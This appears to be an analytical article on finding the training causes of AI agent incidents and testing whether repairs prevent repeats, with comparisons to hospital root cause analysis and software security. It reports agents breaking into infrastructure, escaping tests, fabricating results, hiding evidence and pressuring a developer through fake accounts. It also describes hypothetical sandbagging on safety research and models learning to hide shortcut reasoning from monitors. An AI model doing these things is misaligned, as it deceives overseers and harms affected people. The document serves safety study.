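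A test of another company's model suggests that such behaviour has causes other than weak isolation, so better isolation alone would not remove it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, so it did not have to break out of anything first. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

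### METR's proposal for finding causes in training

METR had recorded similar behaviour before the break-in. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped from test environments, fabricated results and tried to hide evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and information. The 44 cases show that the problem occurred in more than one test, but they don't show how common it was.

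METR (2026) charts incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by what it did to avoid detection, rather than by harm, technical cause or boundary. The Hugging Face agents would score high on the first measure. EchoLeak might score very low, because Copilot may have mistaken an attacker's text for a legitimate request. The measures are useful for deciding when to look for a cause in training, but without access to its reasoning, it is hard to judge whether the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intent.

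METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. To find root causes, it proposes three main steps in addition to reviewing transcripts and interviewing staff.

The first step is to rerun the models in similar situations. Investigators could give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a message board, and see which conditions bring out the behaviour. OpenAI has run one such comparison. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on context, but the experiments don't show where the tendency came from or whether it would return under another prompt.

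Reruns can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. After the AISI incident, newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, good behaviour in a rerun is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

**Searching the training data** would show how often a model had done similar things during training and, if the records include rewards, whether they were rewarded. Investigators would use a language model to sort the records, since there are far too many for people to read. Training is a more likely cause of a behaviour that appeared thousands of times and was usually rewarded than of one that appeared twice, but finding a behaviour in the data doesn't prove that training on it caused the model to repeat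 it later.

Such searches can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered a fourth only in August, when it was assembling material for outside scrutiny by METR and found transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found no other case as serious.

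The third step is to **remove part of the training data and retrain** (ablation). Only this step directly tests whether particular data caused the behaviour. Suppose the original model leaves its permitted environment in 40 of 100 impossible tasks. Investigators retrain it without the episodes that rewarded probing, and the number falls to 12. They also retrain a copy without an equal number of randomly chosen episodes, and that copy still leaves in 38. The episodes that rewarded probing would then be a likely cause, because having less data did not by itself produce the drop.

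If the number had fallen only to 36, the result would be harder to interpret. The probing episodes might be harmless, or the model might have learned the same behavior from other episodes too, like causes joined by "or" in a fault tree. Investigators might have to remove several groups of data, separately and together, and each test requires another training run. They could save money by using a smaller model, but the result might not apply to the large one.

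The METR and Redwood inquiry into the break-in took none of these steps. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, and the researchers could not run the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to the model was a sensible precaution after such an attack, but it also prevented the most basic experiment. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so somebody could still run the experiment in a secure environment.

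### Who sets the terms

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

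Some readers criticised OpenAI for getting credit for an independent investigation while keeping so much control over it. They wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested the law should require this for serious incidents if companies won't agree.

The researchers' own account gives this criticism some support. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to them beyond what they note in the report.

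OpenAI did give the researchers more access when they asked for it. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly all the transcripts linked to the main board. The extra access changed the findings. The researchers had taken "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it usually referred to an agent coordinating hundreds of others. This mistake shows how much a report can get wrong when the company chooses the evidence, and OpenAI could have refused the extra visits.

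METR's arrangements with Anthropic have varied. For the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

Two METR reports on Anthropic since then have dealt with other subjects, but they show how much the terms of such reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the researchers had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that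 Anthropic had done so. Readers therefore at least know that they cannot check the conclusion themselves, but engineers at other companies cannot act on that knowledge.

### A gap that grew during training

It can be difficult to find a cause in training even when the developer has full access.

Suppose staff at an AI company notice that a model does worse work on some safety research without saying so. It abandons working solutions and invents obstacles. The staff then give it matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model completes 30% of the tasks when they are described as safety research and 50% when they are described as making models more capable. An earlier model completes the same share under both descriptions.

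Because the tasks match, the framing explains the gap much better than task difficulty does. If tests of intermediate versions showed the gap growing during reinforcement learning, that would narrow the search to one stage of training. But that stage includes many tasks and rewards, and an overall increase wouldn't show which of them caused it.

An investigator who saw only the finished code would probably conclude that the model lacked the ability, and the natural response would be more training on similar tasks. That might not help if the model can do the work but holds back. If the model objects to a task, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, an open refusal would be better than poor work presented as its best. A good fix would therefore get the model to state its objections rather than make it comply with everything.

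### A symptom suppressed

Training can also hide a symptom and leave its cause in place, as in the 2025 study of models that learned to conceal their reasoning about cheating. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and writes openly about the shortcut in 30 of those 40. Its developer means to penalise the shortcuts but instead penalises the model for writing about them.

After more training, the model still takes 40 shortcuts, but it mentions only 10 in its reasoning, down from 30. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would see a drop of two thirds, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts has tripled from 10 to 30. The training has not removed whatever led the model to take shortcuts.

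This risk applies to OpenAI's repairs after the break-in. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of written reasoning across training and evaluation, and training models more strongly against cheating. The two measures can support each other if the training penalises only a model's actions. If it also penalises the written reasoning, the next group of agents might plan an attack without writing about it, and the monitor that would have caught the July agents could miss them.

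## Evidence on whether fixes prevent repeats

Many repairs can look successful without working, including penalising a model for writing about its shortcuts, so a fix should be judged by whether the same kind of incident happens again. Hospitals have analysed their failures for decades but have collected very little data on repeats. Software security has better evidence, including one case in which a fix removed most of a class of flaws. Researchers have so far counted the responses to AI incidents without checking whether they worked.

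### How hospitals investigate

*Root Cause Analysis*, a US health agency's primer, distinguishes active errors, which occur where people interact with a complex system, from latent errors, the hidden problems behind them. For example, a nurse picking up the wrong vial is an active error, while storing two drugs in nearly identical vials on the same shelf is a latent error.

A root cause analysis has four steps: collecting data, charting the causal factors, identifying root causes and making recommendations. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* diagrams the events before each hospital admission, using nursing-home records and interviews. One entry records that a relative saw swelling and dark urine before a resident's heart attack. A team reading that entry can ask whom the relative told and what happened next.

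According to *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017), hospital investigators have a deadline of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. They are usually local staff, not specialist accident investigators, and they may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience" that lets the hospital avoid a change it considers beyond its powers.

The team then has to choose repairs. Many hospitals rank these with an "action hierarchy", which the US National Patient Safety Foundation included in its 2015 guidance on root cause analysis. The last column below adds rough equivalents for agents:

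| Strength | Repairs in a hospital | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, or equipment that makes the error impossible, such as connectors that do not fit the wrong tube | Removing the agent's permission to delete live data |
| Intermediate | Checklists, better software, a lower workload | An approval screen that shows the combined effect of several steps |
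| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | A firmer instruction in the system prompt |

The fixes are ranked this way because a connector that doesn't fit prevents the mistake even when the nurse is exhausted, while a reminder works only if the nurse remembers it.

### What one hospital chose

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined all 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed US teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any solutions. These 106 produced 499 solutions (the paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages fit the lower figure):

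| Type of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Process change | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reinforcing an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Policy change | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to IT systems | 23 | 4.6% |
| Other | 100 | 20.0% |

Training, policies and counselling make up half of the fixes. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the policy on counting sponges was effective as written and blamed human error. It proposed emphasising the policy again at staff meetings.

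The same kinds of event kept happening. The 302 cases included 25 objects left inside patients, 13 errors in giving medication and nine operations or procedures at the wrong site. Incidents of retained objects continued throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every one. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that the quality and type of the solutions explain the repeats.

That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The study had no comparison hospital, so the events might have been more frequent without the analyses. And about two thirds of the analyses proposed no fix, so some events may have recurred for that reason rather than because a fix was weak.

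The numbers are also too small to show whether any single repair worked. The hospital had about three retained objects a year. If these occur independently and a repair halves the true rate to 1.5, there is still a 19% chance of three or more in the following year. If nothing improves, there is a 20% chance of one or no retained objects that year, which could easily be mistaken for success.

### The wrong lens, twice

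Peerally and colleagues describe a repeat incident in more detail. A patient received the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation at a large hospital. The surgeon had brought one lens into the operating room, and an assistant had brought another, which was the wrong one. The investigators blamed the presence of more than one lens and a failure of double-checking. The action plan included a protocol making the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks.

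A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient. This time the surgeon had chosen it.

The protocol addressed the assistant's part in the first error, but not the possibility that the surgeon would choose the wrong lens. In that respect, it resembles a payload-specific patch. A scanner that compared the lens with the patient's record before the operation could have caught both errors, whoever had picked the lens.

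Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement only between 45% and 70% of recommended actions. A repeat incident can therefore mean that the investigators missed the cause, that they chose a weak fix, or that nobody carried out the fix. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations if they record only the investigation and the next incident.

### Later reviews

More recent research has not filled the gap. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a scoping review of local hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence. Of the studies it reviewed, only Kellogg's reported repeats at all.

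The same review describes a study in which local managers rated 277 actions that their hospitals had implemented. They judged 47.4% "much better", 37.0% "better", and none "worse". However, managers have an interest in believing that their own fixes worked, and their ratings don't measure how many incidents happened afterwards.

Researchers have instead tended to score the recommendations. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, rated recommendations from 43 public hospitals and institutions in Hong Kong as strong, medium or weak. Such ratings show whether investigators follow the hierarchy, but they don't test whether it is right. Bos, van der Laan and Dongelmans (2020), in *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, looked for a validated, user-friendly way to decide which recommendations matter most and found 11 methods, none of which met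 all their criteria.

Root cause analysis may also suit some events better than others. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* cites an argument that the method is a poor fit for rare and complex events such as suicide, where investigators rarely find a root cause. A surgical sponge left inside a patient is a much easier case, because the hospital can describe in advance exactly what must not happen.

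The hierarchy still seems a sensible default. It matches a safety engineering ranking, cited by Kellogg and colleagues, that puts removing the hazard first, guarding against it second, and warning people last. But support for the hierarchy comes mainly from engineering experience. The hospital studies show that investigators often choose weak repairs and that events recur, but not how many repeats stronger repairs would have prevented.

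### One flaw or a class of flaws

In software security, a CVE number identifies one flaw, such as EchoLeak, in a particular product. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that produce such flaws. For example, CWE-787 covers writing data outside the memory set aside for it, and CWE-1427 covers prompt injection.

A company can fix the flaw behind a CVE number with one patch and still have many others of the same class. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious security flaws, has measured how often attackers benefit from this. It studies zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix, and checks whether each is closely related to an earlier one:

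| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Related to earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The figures come from WeLiveSecurity (2021), Stone (2022) and Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*. For 2020, the team counted links to flaws that were already public, while for the first half of 2022 it counted variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

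Stone (2021) argued in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that more thorough investigation and patching could have prevented a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020. Some attackers needed to change only a line or two of code to get a working exploit again. One Internet Explorer flaw, CVE-2020-0674, was a variant of three earlier flaws that attackers had already used. SC Media's *2022 zero days dominated by old vulnerability variants* (2022) gives the example of Follina, a Windows flaw based on a zero-day from the year before.

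This is much more direct evidence than the hospital studies offer, because an analyst compared the code or behaviour of the old flaw with the new one. However, 41% is the share of detected zero-days that were variants, not the share of patches that failed. Calculating the second figure would require knowing how many flaws vendors patched and how many of those patches attackers tried to get around. Most patches may work well. Attackers also have good reason to start from a known flaw, and the team can only count attacks that somebody noticed.

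### Memory safety in Android

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write memory they should not, and attackers can often use these mistakes to take control of a device. Programmers spent decades fixing them one at a time. Languages such as Rust, Kotlin and Java prevent most of them by design. Rust's compiler, for instance, rejects ordinary code that could use memory after the program has released it.

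Around 2019, Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025, according to Google's Android security team. The annual number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common.

Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, while older code improves as people find and fix its flaws. Writing new code in a different language therefore removed the main source of vulnerabilities.

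The team also reported in November 2025 that Android's Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. This is not a controlled experiment, since the Rust code is newer and researchers have had less time to examine it. But age alone can't easily explain a difference that large, and there is a known mechanism for it.

The fix is limited because programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in sections of code marked "unsafe", and because a memory-safe program can still send a file to the wrong person. Android's example is convincing partly because Google could say precisely which class of flaws it was removing.

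### How organisations respond to AI incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents. It was first published in March 2026 and has since been revised. The researchers started with 9,705 entries, each represented by one media article: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions that people or organisations took after each incident. It found none in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an incident. A formatting problem eliminated nine more, leaving 6,893 to classify.

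They extended an MIT taxonomy of risk controls from four categories to eight:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Risk management, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security controls | Model security, content filters |
| Operational processes | Testing, monitoring, investigating the incident |
| Transparency and accountability | Reporting, disclosure, user training |
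| Corrective and restrictive actions | Disabling a feature, pausing a launch |
| Legal and regulatory actions | Lawsuits, fines, government investigations |
| Financial and market controls | Compensation, removal from an app store |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act |

GPT-5-mini gave each entry up to five labels from the 32 subcategories. The most common label was "incident investigation", which appeared in 30% to 43% of entries, depending on the database. Legal and regulatory actions appeared in 34% to 45% of entries, and avoidance or denial in 3% to 4%.

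Among the new categories, corrective and restrictive actions come closest to a change in the system's design, though no category matches exactly. They appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of entries. The published shares also imply that technical controls and governance together received about 15% of all labels in each database, so technical controls alone received less. Reported design changes therefore seem to be a minority of responses, although the taxonomy doesn't allow an exact figure.

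Even a restriction may not last. After errors in AI-written articles at the technology site CNET, its parent company paused them, and CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. (GPT-5-mini did not label the pause as a restriction.)

Lawyers in New York, Utah and California filed briefs citing cases that an AI tool had invented. Courts imposed penalties, including a $5,000 fine in New York and $31,000 in costs in California, but the records contain no mention of restrictions on the tools. A fine may make one firm more careful but leave other firms just as likely to use the same tool without checking its citations.

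The labels are reasonably consistent. On 300 entries, two human annotators reached a pooled kappa of 0.76, and GPT-5-mini agreed with each of them slightly more closely than they did with each other. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 86.7% of 375 extracted statements faithful to their articles.

The sources are a bigger limitation. Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet change to a tool's permissions, so the real share of technical repairs is probably higher. But the taxonomy counts promises as well as completed repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues say they did not test whether any response prevented a repeat.

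### How far the evidence applies to agents

The software evidence applies most directly to the ordinary code around a model. A database can reject an agent's deletion commands in the same way it rejects a person's. The Project Zero counts are also relevant to prompt injection, since rewording a blocked attack is even easier than altering an exploit. But natural language has no equivalent of Rust's compiler, which rejects code containing many kinds of memory error.

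The hospital evidence supports being sceptical of instructions and reminders, but retraining a model shouldn't automatically go at the bottom of the hierarchy, because it differs from training staff. A staff training session may change little, and employees leave. Retraining a model affects every later run of the retrained version, and engineers can test the result thousands of times.

Agents also behave probabilistically, so a few clean runs prove little. If a fault still occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance that 300 independent test runs will miss it is

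(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

An engineer could therefore declare the fault fixed after 300 clean runs and be wrong.

Developers replace models within months, which makes it harder to tell whether a fix worked. If a company adds an instruction in March, changes the model in May and sees no repeat by August, either change could be responsible, or neither. An instruction that worked on the old model also needs retesting on the new one, whereas removed permissions stay removed whatever the model, unless somebody restores them.

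It is also unknown how many times agents were run in total, with or without incidents, so a rise in publicly reported repeats could reflect wider use rather than a failed fix.

Peerally and colleagues identify another difficulty that applies to agents, the "problem of many hands". A hospital can't redesign a supplier's equipment, so its investigators tend to assign the fix to their own staff. A company using someone else's agent is in a similar position, and it may never learn whether another customer has had the same failure.

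### A study that would measure recurrence

Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking responses to later outcomes, such as whether similar incidents recur and how long recovery takes. Researchers could start with existing catalogues by checking, as Project Zero does, whether each new agent flaw is a variant of one already fixed. That would show how often known problems return, but not how often fixes fail.

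Researchers would need a developer's logs to measure failure rates. Before the study, they would define a repeat by the missing control, such as "the agent changes live data without approval", so that a differently worded command still counts. They would log every run in which the agent had access to live data, along with the model version, the repair and whether the company had installed it. They would randomly assign customers to receive the repair immediately or several weeks later.

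A formula gives the approximate number of runs needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the repair, and the two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the repair cuts failures from one in 10,000 runs to one in 20,000, each group needs about 470,000 runs. Runs by the same customer tend to resemble each other, so the number needed would be higher.

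That is feasible for a popular coding agent. But a hospital like Kellogg's, which performs 35,000 operations a year and leaves an object inside the patient in roughly one of every 11,000, would need about 15 years of operations for each group.

The researchers should count attempts as well as harm. If engineers remove the agent's permission to delete, it may try just as often and fail every time, whereas if they retrain the model, it may try less often but succeed whenever it does. A count of harm alone could make the two repairs look equally good until a later model tries more often. The study should also record completed tasks and new kinds of failure because, as Peerally and colleagues warn, a repair can create new risks.

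Attacks need a separate test because their frequency depends on how many people are trying. Independent testers could attack the system for the same amount of time before and after a repair, inventing new payloads if they wish. Reviewers who don't know which repair the company chose would then decide whether each successful attack repeats the original failure.

It would be wrong to leave some customers exposed to a serious flaw just to compare repairs. The company could instead protect everyone's live data immediately and compare the weaker and stronger repairs on copies of the system, where deleting a database harms no one.
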